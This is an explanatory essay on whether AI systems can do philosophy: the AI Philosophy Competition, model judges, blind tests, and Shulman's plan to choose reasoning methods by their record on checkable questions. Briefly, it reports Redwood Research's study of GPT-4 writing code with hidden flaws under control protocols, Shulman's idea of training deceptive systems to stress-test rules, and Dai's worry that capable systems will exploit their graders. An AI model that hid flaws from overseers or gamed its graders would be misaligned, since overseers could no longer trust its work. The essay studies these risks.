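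Expert ratings are slow to collect, so De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a model rate its own arguments. They took 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that the character in each could fulfil either of two duties but not both. Gemma-4 4B, a small Google model, then argued each dilemma from five perspectives, such as Kant's and the utilitarians'. For each one it wrote eight answers and compared every pair in both orders, which took 56 judgements. Training rewarded the answers that won these comparisons.

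After training, the model was more decisive on moral questions but did not judge them better. On ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of cases before training and 6.6% afterwards. But when people described a conflict they were involved in, it sided with them about as often as before (45.3% before training and 44.0% after). It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's way of framing a problem. On a test of matching fables to their morals, which has agreed answers, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

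De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the training favoured words like "must" and "should" more than any other feature they measured, so the model was apparently learning to sound like someone with a good argument. As a judge, the model agreed with people about 93% of the time when they strongly preferred one of two arguments, but it did little better than chance when they were nearly evenly divided. A larger model judged more consistently, so the method might work better with one.

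A model that judges too generously would instead reward work that experts reject. Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tried the philosophers' cycle of definition, counterexample and repair with language models. According to OpenTrain's summary, running the cycle for longer made the definitions wordier but no more accurate. Experts rejected many of the models' counterexamples, while a model acting as judge accepted about twice as many as the experts did. If developers had used that judge to supply rewards, experts would have rejected about half of the counterexamples it rewarded.

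## The AI Philosophy Competition and the judging of AI-written philosophy

Ratings of short criticisms can show whether a model recognises a good objection. A philosopher also has to find a claim worth defending and defend it for several pages. Zachary Goodsell, of the National University of Singapore, and Elliott Thornley have organised the first AI Philosophy Competition to find out how well AI systems can do this. The results are due at the end of January 2027.

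### The rules and the judges

In the announcement *AI Philosophy Competition*, Goodsell and Thornley note that AI is now exceptionally good at mathematics and coding, and ask how good it is at philosophy. Entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic until 31 October 2026. An AI system had to write most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain their method in a separate report. The competition offers $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 for the three best essays and another $5,000 for creative methods. Forethought, which published Bentham's Bulldog's essay, is paying for the competition.

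The judges include David Chalmers, who has measured how much philosophers disagree, Herman Cappelen, who denies that they use intuitions as evidence, and Branden Fitelson, who used a theorem prover on Zalta's theory of abstract objects. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* calls the panel good but objects that it leans towards fairly technical areas, where language models might do better. The objection is fair, since at least half of the twelve judges initially announced often use logic, probability or decision theory, and none is mainly a historian of philosophy. Entrants who looked at the list had a reason to submit technical essays, but these judges are well placed to find mistakes in such essays.

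### What the results could show

Unless the judges withhold the prizes, someone will win even if every essay is bad, so the judges' comments on the best essays will matter more than the ranking. Leiter Reports describes two possible outcomes. The judges might find the essays poor, or they might find that AI-assisted work in formal epistemology, the study of belief using probability theory, is as good as work done without AI. The post jokes that universities can stop hiring formal epistemologists in the second case.

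Poor essays would show that the entrants couldn't get good philosophy out of the models they had in autumn 2026, but they would be only weak evidence about what AI systems could do with more effort. The prizes total $11,000, far less than AI companies spend on mathematics, and Strohmaier points out that nobody has specialised these systems for philosophical originality.

Good essays in formal epistemology would be weak evidence for the general-reasoning hypothesis, because the subject is so close to mathematics that such essays are fairly likely under both hypotheses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that their probability is 0.7 under the general-reasoning hypothesis and 0.55 under the verifier hypothesis. Seeing them would then raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 56%. An excellent essay on friendship or punishment would be stronger evidence. If its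 probabilities were 0.4 and 0.2, it would raise the probability of the general-reasoning hypothesis from 50% to 67%.

How much the entrants contributed will also matter. An entrant who gave the model an original thesis and asked it to write the essay had already done much of the philosophy. The reports on method should help show this, if entrants are honest.

The limit of three essays also makes the results harder to interpret, because an entrant could have generated a thousand drafts and then needed a way to pick the best. If a model picked them, a good result would be evidence that AI can judge philosophy as well as write it. If a philosopher picked them, the model may have written only one good essay in the thousand. A mathematician with a thousand formal proofs could use Lean to find the valid ones.

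A commenter on the announcement asks whether the winning methods will only patch weaknesses that AI companies would fix anyway or make AI better at philosophy in general. A prompt that stops a model from padding its prose would be a patch, while a procedure that helps a model find the hidden premise in any argument would be a more general improvement.

The competition has no human essays for comparison, and the judges know that AI wrote most of what they are reading, which could make them too harsh or too generous. The Marc Sanders Foundation is trying a different design in 2027. Its one-time extra prize in the philosophy of mind will allow AI help without requiring it, and authors must remove anything that reveals whether they used it (Weinberg, 2026, *Sanders Foundation Adds New Prize for 2027*). If AI-assisted essays did better than the others, the judges' attitude to AI couldn't explain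 it. But the authors who used AI might be better or worse philosophers than those who didn't, which could also affect the results.

### How judging an essay differs from checking a proof

Someone checking a proof looks for a step that doesn't follow, but a judge of an essay has to ask whether the premises are plausible, whether the argument is new and whether the conclusion matters. The last two questions are needed because an essay can be worthless even if it contains no false sentences.

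An error in a proof is usually in a definite place, like the sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts, but the faults in AI-written philosophy are often omissions. Kenny Easwaran, a competition judge and journal editor, reports in Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* that some of the papers he suspected of being AI-written set up formal machinery and never used it, or promised arguments they never gave. Daniel Greco, another judge, has seen papers that go on for pages and say very little. A reader can't find a missing argument by checking each sentence, only by reading the whole paper and knowing what it needed.

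This makes judging slow. Suppose entrants submit 200 essays and each essay needs three judges to spend an hour apiece on it. Judging would take 600 hours, or 50 hours for each of twelve judges. A person checking a proof can stop at the first error that can't be repaired, but a judge who finds a bad argument in an essay has to keep reading, because a good one may follow.

Correct mathematics isn't always worth reading either. In a comment on *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* at Daily Nous, Easwaran says that someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI told him about using AI to generate about 1,000 mathematical papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to solve open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading, partly because many of the correct ones were so badly written. Mathematicians still learn from a badly written paper that the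 theorem is true, but there is usually nothing to gain from a philosophy paper that isn't worth reading.

According to Weinberg, Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proofs read as if someone on psychedelics had written them, though she thought people could learn a lot from "the aliens". Mathematicians can check a proof even if it is clumsily written, but AI-written philosophy tends to read smoothly, which can make its arguments look better than they are. Weinberg (2026), in *New*, quotes Seth Lazar as saying that AI systems can now produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one attempt.

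Weinberg (2026), in *A Request from an AI*, explains that AI agents may enter the competition if a person supplies a real name and email address. An agent called Clips, running on a DeepSeek model, had written a 2,300-word essay but had no such person. It complained to Weinberg that the prize would go to a work whose author couldn't hold it, and that the results would show only what an AI does "when a human vouches". This sounds clever, but Weinberg couldn't tell what the objection was. Clips may have meant that it is misleading to treat the person as the winner, or that AI systems would write different philosophy if nobody had to vouch for them. It gave no evidence for the second claim.

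Models acting as judges seem especially vulnerable to good style. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews by people and by AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a model acting as judge gave them 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490, on the Elo scale used for ranking chess players. On the usual version of that scale, a human draft would beat a GPT-5.2 draft in about one comparison in 280,000. The same model agreed moderately well with experts about whether a review covered the right literature, which is easier to check.

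Expert philosophers should be harder to fool, but they also rely on trust when they read. One reader on Daily Nous noticed that they had always assumed a human author's difficult passages would make sense in the end, but no longer knew whether the effort would be worthwhile when the author was Claude. Judges may miss a good argument if they give up on such passages, or supply an argument the model left out if they read too charitably.

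If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true, but the competition's judges, who are able philosophers, may all find an essay's argument interesting and well made and still reject its conclusion.

AI systems are already useful for checking human work in quantitative subjects. *Skill Issue* (Skorburg 2026) reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt ran twenty of his own published papers through an AI reviewing tool, and that 272 of its 278 comments identified real issues. Skorburg asks whether philosophers should use such tools too. They probably should, at least to find misquotations and invalid steps. But it would be hard to produce a figure like Litt's for philosophy, because an author and a critic will often disagree about whether an objection is good.

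### Pfau's test against the Stanford Encyclopedia

Jacob Pfau designed a shorter test in *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on a prediction market website. He planned to recruit three judges who had a philosophy degree or were studying for one. Each would read short summaries of four ideas, three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and one from an AI system, and rank the ideas by how impressive each would be coming from a peer. The AI would pass if at least two judges did not rank its idea last.

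Pfau tried to make the comparison fair. The summaries would describe earlier views so that the judges could assess each idea's originality. Nobody could prompt the AI with ideas from the same area of philosophy. When a commenter warned that Pfau could help the AI by picking dull encyclopedia entries, he changed the rules so that the judges would summarise entries for one another. He could still pick the best of the AI's ideas.

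The pass mark is low. If a judge ranked the four ideas at random, the AI's idea would avoid last place with probability 3/4. The probability of passing at least two of three such judges is

(3/4)³ + 3 × (3/4)² × (1/4) = 54/64, or about 84%.

The same calculation applies if the AI's idea is exactly as good as the others. So a pass could mean that the AI had matched the encyclopedia, or that the judges couldn't tell good ideas from bad ones in a one-page summary.

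Pfau estimated that the AI would have about a 60% chance of passing even with a clearly weaker idea, one that would beat a typical encyclopedia idea only a quarter of the time. He suspected that this estimate was too high, and it probably is, because his formula treats the three comparisons as independent even though they all involve the same AI idea.

Another model of the ranking has a judge fill the places from first to last by drawing tickets from a hat. Each encyclopedia idea has three tickets and the AI's idea has one, so the AI's idea beats any particular rival a quarter of the time, as in Pfau's example. It comes last with probability 9/10 × 6/7 × 3/4, or 58%, so it passes one judge 42% of the time and the whole test 38% of the time.

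Suppose you start out giving a 50% probability that the AI's idea is as good as the encyclopedia's and 50% that it is weaker in this way. A pass raises the first probability to 69%, while a failure lowers it to 20%. The failure is more informative because an idea as good as the others would fail only 16% of the time. If you also suspect that the judges are ranking more or less at random, a pass should raise your confidence even less.

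In late 2025, bettors put the chance of the AI passing the test at 16%. They may have expected its ideas to be very weak or to fail the originality requirement. Either result would be a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the test used three judges and 2025 models.

### Dennett's imitator and other blind tests

A 2023 experiment shows that style can mislead readers. Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett and the model the same ten questions, then showed people Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model. Random guessing would identify Dennett's answer 20% of the time. The researchers expected experts on his work to identify it 80% of the time, but the 25 experts they tested did so only 51% of the time.

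If experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random among the five, then a score of 51% means that they recognised it about 39% of the time, since 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI's use in research, interprets the result as showing that models can produce texts comparable to a philosopher's and that experts can still detect differences.

The result is stronger evidence that the judges' task was hard than that GPT-3 was good at philosophy. GPT-3 usually got the answer wrong when multiplying two two-digit numbers, and few people would have trusted it to produce a sound argument. Yet the judges often mistook its short answers for those of one of the most famous philosophers alive at the time. Today's models reason far better, but the experiment is a good reason not to infer this from the quality of their prose.

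The three-year study by Meng and colleagues, in which philosophers narrowed what they counted as philosophical thinking, also included a blind test. Participants, some of them students, rated philosophical answers without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them (Meng 2025). According to Weinberg, in these ratings they credited the AI's answers with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers, although in interviews they had come to doubt that the AI could think philosophically at all.

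Meng and colleagues see this as a failure to update. That may be right, but the participants weren't necessarily inconsistent. Someone can think an answer is original and still deny that its author understands it. The participants may also have given more weight to experience and responsibility, which an anonymous answer can't show. Either way, philosophers' general opinions about AI are a bad substitute for blind ratings of its work.

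### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

Eric Schwitzgebel doesn't think philosophers should judge all writing blind. He argues, as Daily Nous reports, that people don't have time to fully assess everything they read, and that expert authorship is some evidence that a paper is worth reading. In his view, experts currently think better than language models, and their choice of words reflects knowledge they may not be aware of having. An expert's approval of a model's draft is weaker evidence, because it is easy to accept a nearly right word once it is on the page. He concludes that journals should reject AI-written submissions, though he allows other uses of AI in writing.

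Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take the opposite view in *Publishing Robots*. They imagine that Bob writes an excellent paper in his sleep and that the referees accept it before learning how he wrote it. They think the journal should still publish it, and that the same applies to an excellent paper by an AI. This is convincing when we already know that the paper is excellent, but Schwitzgebel's argument is about what to do when we don't know that.

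Dale Miller replied to Schwitzgebel that if a paper has appeared in a leading journal like *Ethics*, it hardly matters whether a person wrote it, because the referees have provided much better evidence. Another commenter answered that published papers vary greatly in quality and the author has usually thought about the subject much more than the referees.

Who is right depends on how reliable referees are. Suppose that 30% of human submissions and 5% of AI-written ones are good, and that referees accept half of the good papers and 5% of the bad ones. Then 81% of the published human papers and 34% of the published AI-written ones are good, so authorship still matters a great deal when judging whether a published paper is good. If referees still accepted half of the good papers but only one in a thousand bad ones, the figures would be 99.5% and 96%, and authorship would hardly matter.

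Lean is like the second kind of referee. Matthew Braham asked on Daily Nous whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading if an AI produced it. Kris Rhodes replied that the real question was whether to read something that an AI merely claims is a proof, and he thought the answer was still no. Alpöge and Claude avoided this problem when they proved the hypothesis in November 2026, because other people could confirm the result without reading the proof. Philosophers can't confirm a result that way, so Schwitzgebel's evidence is worth much more to them than to mathematicians.

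His argument still has two weaknesses. It assumes that human experts are better than AI systems at philosophy, and good essays in the competition would be a reason to doubt that. It also requires people to know whether a person or an AI wrote a paper. Eli Alshanetsky points out that there is no public way to verify that a person did, so a ban would depend on authors' honesty and editors' hunches. Maximilian Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance, although the figure depends on the detection software and how many false alarms it allows.

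Eva and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that journals consider an AI-written paper only after at least one person has read it, checked its citations and vouched for its quality. A journal could limit each person to one such paper a year. This would restore some of the evidence that Schwitzgebel wants, because a philosopher who could vouch for only one paper a year would have a reason to choose carefully. The competition's rule is much weaker, since the person who submits an AI agent's essay only has to provide a name and handle the correspondence.

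### The record so far

In October 2026, Strohmaier wrote that there was no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He was arguing that AI would transform the field, so he had good reason to mention a case if he knew of one. No clear example has appeared since. Pensatura, which Clay describes as limited for now to philosophical questions about AI research, has no documented solution yet.

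The closest thing to a success may be Leo-II's discovery that the axioms in Gödel's manuscript are inconsistent, which human readers had missed for decades. But this result was purely logical and other programs could check it, so it fits the verifier hypothesis.

Editors' experience of AI-written papers is discouraging. Easwaran suspected about a dozen submissions of being AI-written. About half of them argued that AI can't be a knower or give testimony, and only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee. But he probably wouldn't have noticed a paper whose author used AI skilfully, so his sample is likely to make AI look worse than it is. Weinberg also links to the case of a journal that deliberately published a largely AI-written article, which at least shows that not all such work is hopeless.

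Some of AI's successes in philosophy may be hidden. If Noichl's estimate is roughly right, AI has contributed to many published papers, and some of their best ideas may have come from a model. An author has little reason to advertise this, whereas OpenAI had good reason to advertise its 722 manuscripts. The lack of documented successes is therefore weaker evidence against AI's philosophical ability than it would be if everyone reported what AI contributed to their work.

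People also disagree about what would count as success. Kaufman thinks philosophy is more like literature than science, and that it matters whose outlook and voice a work expresses. On this view, the competition's judges could admire an AI's essay and still be wrong to count it as good philosophy. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero replied on Leiter Reports that even if philosophers never settle the big questions, they accumulate results about which arguments fail and why. Much of this work involves trying objections to a theory until one succeeds, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become better at it than people.

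This suggests judging an objection by whether it makes a leading philosopher change an argument they would prefer to keep, a standard that doesn't depend on a panel's taste. McKay and Johnson's example of the untossed coin made van Inwagen change such an argument, about free will, which he had defended for years. If an AI system found such an objection, and the record showed that the idea was the system's own, even people who disliked its prose would have to count it as a result.

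## Carl Shulman's proposal to choose reasoning methods by their record on checkable questions

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has proposed testing AI systems' methods of reasoning on checkable questions, then trusting the best methods on questions nobody can check, such as those in philosophy. The plan can work only if doing well on checkable questions predicts doing well on the others. Anyone who expects AI's success in mathematics to carry over to philosophy makes a similar assumption.

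### How the proposal works

Bentham's Bulldog calls it "the Carl plan" and thinks it is arguably the most promising way to get AI to do philosophy. Developers would train a number of extremely capable AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. The rules could differ in:

- how much weight to give intuitions
- whether to trust intuitions about particular cases more than intuitions about general principles
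- how to rank the virtues of a theory, such as simplicity and scope
- how much fit with the data to give up for a simpler theory
- how to extend lessons from observation to questions that observation can't settle

Developers would score the systems on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best ones philosophical questions. Suppose one system favors simple theories, so it keeps the definition of knowledge as justified true belief and accepts that Smith, in Gettier's example, knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Another gives more weight to intuitions about cases and rejects the definition. If the second system was better at forecasting elections and predicting the results of experiments, anyone following the proposal would agree with Gettier that justified true belief is not always knowledge.

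The word "constitution" comes from Anthropic's method of training an AI system to follow written principles. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) points out that Anthropic's principles mostly concern what a system says and does, whereas an epistemic constitution would govern how it forms beliefs. That is harder to enforce, because a developer can filter out insulting answers but may not be able to tell from an answer how the system weighed the evidence.

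In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman gives more practical examples of rules. One is to ask whether you would accept an argument if it favoured the other political side, and another is to state your hypothesis before you see the data. He says that only about half of the results in prestigious scientific journals may hold up when other researchers repeat the work, but that results hold up about as often as they should when a journal commits to publishing a study before its results are known. If one rule can make that much difference to human scientists, it is reasonable to look for rules that do the same for AI systems.

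Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, because a long enough rule book could just list the answers to the test questions. He would also train an AI system to deceive people while obeying the rules, and keep improving the rules until the system failed. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried something similar with programming. They had GPT-4 write code with hidden flaws and tested ways of getting useful programs from it without letting the flaws through, with some success. This would be much harder in philosophy, because someone has to know when the deception has worked, and it is easier to show a hidden flaw in a program than in an argument about free will.

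Shulman thinks that on many disputed questions, AI systems' answers might still not be very accurate but would be far better than the ones people reach now. For example, when the evidence makes a claim 70% likely, people with opposite agendas may act as if the probability were 0% or 100%. An unbiased estimate would help both sides.

### How much selection could achieve

A simple model shows what the plan depends on. It is only an illustration, since real systems may not fit it. Give each system a score X for its record on checkable questions and a score Y for how well it does on uncheckable ones. Measure both in standard deviations above or below the average system, and suppose that they are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

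Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

where Z is everything about a system's philosophical ability that its record doesn't reveal. Z is independent of X and averages zero, so picking the system with the highest X does nothing to improve Z. The chosen system's expected Y is therefore ρ times the expected highest X, which depends on the number of systems, N.

| N | Expected highest X | Expected Y if ρ = 0.2 | Expected Y if ρ = 0.5 | Expected Y if ρ = 0.8 |
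|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 |

If the correlation ρ is 0, selection doesn't help, however many systems there are. The correlation also matters more than the number of systems. Choosing from 10,000 systems when ρ is 0.2 is no better than choosing from ten when ρ is 0.5.

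The best of 100 systems could still be poor at philosophy, with about an 8% chance of being worse than average if ρ is 0.5 and about a 30% chance if ρ is 0.2. Bentham's Bulldog suggests reducing this risk by combining the views of several systems with good records. If ρ is 0.5, the ten best of 100 would be only 0.86 standard deviations above average, but they would have well below a 1% chance of being worse than average as a group. This assumes that their remaining errors are independent, which they wouldn't be if the systems had all learnt from the same writing.

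The scores are also relative to the average system. Suppose the average system answers 40% of philosophical questions correctly, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. A system 1.25 standard deviations above average would answer 45% correctly. If all the systems started with the same wrong intuition, choosing among them couldn't remove it.

The correlation could even be negative. A rule to ignore every belief you can't test might help a system in physics, but in ethics it would leave almost nothing to reason from. If the systems with the best records owed their success to rules like this, they would be worse at philosophy than the rest.

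### Looking for evidence about the correlation

Measuring ρ directly would require both scores for each system, and nobody can measure Y, so the evidence has to be indirect. If people could measure Y, they would use it to choose the systems and would not need X.

Shulman suggests testing the rules on questions that were once out of reach, such as whether a system that follows them could forecast quantum mechanics using only the data available in 1900. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), which credits many of its ideas to Shulman, describes a more gradual approach. Researchers would find out which kinds of reasoning work for forecasts that can be checked within a year, then use them for longer forecasts. They would want lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to succeed, because it is hard to know when a 100,000-word prompt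 that happens to work will stop working. They could then use models trained only on old data to test whether the lessons hold over decades.

Keeping later knowledge out of such a model is difficult. People edit web pages after the date on them, and there may be too little writing from before 1900 to train a capable model. Developers could use modern models to generate more text in the style of the period, but those models have been trained on material about quantum mechanics, and some of it might appear in the text they generate.

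There is also only one history to test on. Shulman notes that if you adjust a system until it predicts quantum mechanics, you have also given it a hint about nuclear weapons. Researchers could compare thousands of sets of rules on a few great discoveries, but they would learn little about whether the best set would work on the next discovery. Experiments eventually confirmed quantum mechanics, so even a perfect score on such discoveries would show only that the rules work on questions people later manage to check.

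Old philosophical questions that now have answers, such as whether matter consists of atoms, have the same drawback. They may well have always been the philosophical questions most like science, so a test based on them would probably overestimate ρ.

Reasoning methods could also be tested on philosophical questions whose answers people already feel sure of. When a reader at Forethought objected that good reasoning might differ between checkable and uncheckable questions, Bentham's Bulldog agreed that the plan should probably include these philosophical questions. The essay's examples of philosophical knowledge include the falsity of logical positivism and of average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. But a system may simply have read what philosophers think of these views, and people most want answers to the questions they feel least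 sure about.

The reader replied that we can also ask whether the rules are plausible in themselves. For instance, if the winning systems did well by giving intuitions very little weight, we might decide that this suits physics better than ethics and adjust the rules. That seems sensible, but whoever makes the adjustment has to rely on their own philosophical judgement, which the plan was supposed to improve on.

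Experts' ratings of philosophical criticisms can roughly substitute for part of Y, and the measured benefit of mathematical training on those ratings was small. But the comparison involved only one pair of models, and their developers hadn't given them different rules of reasoning.

A single value of ρ may also hide large differences between questions. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know that stars still exist after they have moved too far away for us to see them again. Another reader pointed out that this belief rests on well-tested physics, in which the edge of what we can see has no special importance. Rules that work in physics should therefore work well here, even though nobody can check the answer. It is much less clear that they would help decide how much a pig's pain matters compared with a person's.

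### Dai and Williamson on whether philosophy is different

Wei Dai expects the correlation to be low. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* quotes his view that we understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two sets of methods don't look very similar. He therefore finds it "suspicious" that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well for both.

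Dai supports this by pointing out that mathematics and science have formal models of ideal reasoning, while philosophy has nothing like them. Mathematics has logic and set theory. For science he mentions Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. It gives every computer program that could have produced the data so far a weight of 1/2ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits. Suppose the data are 0101010101. A program that prints "01" repeatedly might take 10 bits, while one that prints these ten digits and then only 1s might take 20. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as much weight, so the next digit is very probably 0. No computer can complete the calculation, but the theory defines exactly what it means to prefer simple explanations that fit the data.

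A model like this lets you work out why a rule succeeds and whether it should succeed elsewhere. Dai is right that applying a rule to philosophy is riskier without such a model, because you have only the rule's record to go on. But scientists made enormous progress for centuries before Solomonoff, so a field can have reliable methods that nobody has formalised. Philosophers also have to decide whether Solomonoff's preference for short programs is justified, which suggests that his theory hasn't fully explained good reasoning in science either.

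In an online exchange, someone reminded Dai that he is good at both philosophy and cryptography, and asked whether intelligence and careful thinking might explain both. Dai answered that most cryptographers are intelligent and careful but not particularly good at philosophy. He guessed that they might lack good philosophical intuitions. If so, an AI system could also lack those intuitions despite an excellent record on checkable questions.

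Timothy Williamson holds nearly the opposite view. He argues that philosophical thought differs much less from other thought than many philosophers suppose. He calls this position "anti-exceptionalism", according to Stoljar's (2025) review of the book *Philosophical Methodology*. Williamson counts both philosophy and mathematics as sciences, though not natural ones. He thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. Theoretical physics, for example, might be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics.

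Williamson usually argues by denying that a supposed difference between philosophy and science is real or important. For example, he rejects the claim that philosophers study words or concepts while scientists study things. A philosopher of knowledge, he says, is interested in knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird". He also thinks philosophy advances through small contributions from thousands of people. If so, large numbers of AI systems could work on it in parallel.

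*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* concludes that AI systems able to automate the other sciences could automate philosophy too. Its author leaned towards Williamson six months earlier but now thinks, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right.

Critics reply that Williamson's claims don't address feedback. AI systems that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would soon find that their machines didn't work, but if they adopted a terrible moral theory, nothing in the world would force them to notice. One critic replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in a list of Williamson's claims and found that most of them sounded about as plausible, which suggests that we learn little about how easy a field is to automate by calling it a science.

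The objection is strong, although Shulman's plan partly answers it by borrowing methods from fields that do have feedback. But if AI systems apply a rule from physics to ethics and it misleads them, there may be no sign of the error. In medicine, by contrast, if a statistical method borrowed from physics misleads doctors, someone eventually finds out because patients fail to recover.

Williamson's view suggests a way to estimate ρ. Researchers could score 100 sets of rules in mathematics, medicine, forecasting and law, and calculate the correlation for each pair of fields. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If philosophy is no more unusual than the other fields, ρ should fall in that range, and the best of the 100 sets would be between 0.75 and 1.76 standard deviations above average in philosophy. If Dai is right, ρ could be well below 0.3. The estimate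 would depend on who is right about philosophy, but the study would at least show how much their disagreement matters. Very low correlations even among the checkable fields would count against the plan whoever is right.

### Philosophical debate and chess

Another reason for pessimism is that philosophical arguments may be as hard to check as they are to find. In a discussion of Dai's and Williamson's views, one contributor compared philosophy to chess. To show that a move is best, you have to show that it leads to a good position against every possible reply, given your best answer to each, and so on. To show that an argument is good, you might similarly need to answer every objection, then every objection to those answers, and so on. Computer scientists have proved that, for chess on arbitrarily large boards, confirming the best move is as hard, in general, as finding it.

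Someone objected that if you think a move is best only because you have tried all the others, you haven't learnt anything you can use in another position. They asked for an example of useful knowledge that isn't far easier to check than to acquire. The discussion didn't produce a clear one. That may support the objection, but it could also mean that people tend to count something as useful knowledge only once they have an easy way to check it.

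Chess also gives some reason for hope, because it shows that a system can become very good at making judgements it cannot prove. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learnt to play far better than any person, mainly by playing against itself, even though nobody can prove that most of a strong player's moves are best. It could learn this way because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw under rules nobody disputes. Two AI systems could also practise by arguing about free will, but someone would have to judge who had won because no agreed rules would settle it.

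### Letting each generation grade the next

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an alternative that relies on philosophical judgement from the start. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to produce systems slightly better than most philosophers. Those systems would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. At each stage the graders would try to reward skill whether or not they agreed with the conclusion, although they would treat a sufficiently absurd conclusion as evidence of bad reasoning.

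This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as Parfit's readers seem to. A reader at Forethought saw no obvious reason to believe that people can do this. Parfit's readers have also had decades of other philosophers' reactions to help them. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ability might fail at some level, but thinks it would be surprising if it stopped abruptly.

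Small mistakes in grading could also add up. Suppose each generation keeps 90% of what the original philosophers meant by good reasoning and replaces the rest with something that merely impresses the graders, such as a confident tone. After ten generations, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) of the original standard would remain. A series of theorem provers wouldn't drift like this, because Lean could check every generation's work against the same rules. The problem can begin in the first round, as it did with the small model that learnt from its own ratings of moral arguments and became more decisive but no more accurate.

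Developers could train several separate lines of systems and see whether they reach the same conclusions. They could also combine the two plans, using systems with good records on checkable questions as the first AI graders. Bentham's Bulldog would most trust answers that very different methods agree on, and thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could, in principle, build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

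### What Carlsmith thinks AI philosophy needs

Carlsmith's view falls between Dai's and Williamson's. He suggests that a lot of philosophy may be ordinary clear thinking combined with logic, attention to the facts and habits that have worked in fields with definite answers, such as preferring simple theories. If so, ρ should be above zero. But he explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick tests. You can't yet check a forecast about 2040, but you can check the same forecaster's predictions for next month. In ethics, you can observe that people's moral views have changed, or that they have come to agree, but you can never observe that the new views are correct.

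He therefore recommends working on several things at once. Developers could collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, ideally from people who had to apply a principle to a new situation in practice, since academic papers are mostly about theory. They could train related skills, and he names logic and mathematics first, then lawyers' analytical skills, good forecasters' calibration and poets' sensitivity to language. They could also get the best human philosophers to grade AI systems' work, develop ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and study how systems change their moral views when they have time to reflect.

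Carlsmith's main example of why this matters is manipulation. Suppose an AI system can predict that a woman will approve of a plan described one way and reject the same plan described another way. To avoid manipulating her, it can't just ask her which description is fair, because her answer would depend on how it phrased the question. It has to extend our idea of manipulation to a situation that people have rarely faced, and no forecasting record would show whether it had done so correctly.

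Carlsmith doesn't think AI systems need perfect philosophical judgement to be safe. A system doesn't need a subtle theory to see that it shouldn't kill people or lie about its motives, and on many other questions a well-behaved system could ask for help. Dai replied that Carlsmith underestimates the difficulties, including the cost of human grading and the risk that very capable systems will exploit the graders' weaknesses. He also argued that philosophers disagree so much that much of what they would teach an AI system must be wrong. His greatest worry is that AI systems will overtake people in most other subjects first, and that by the time anyone realises the systems are poor at philosophy, it will be too late to pause.
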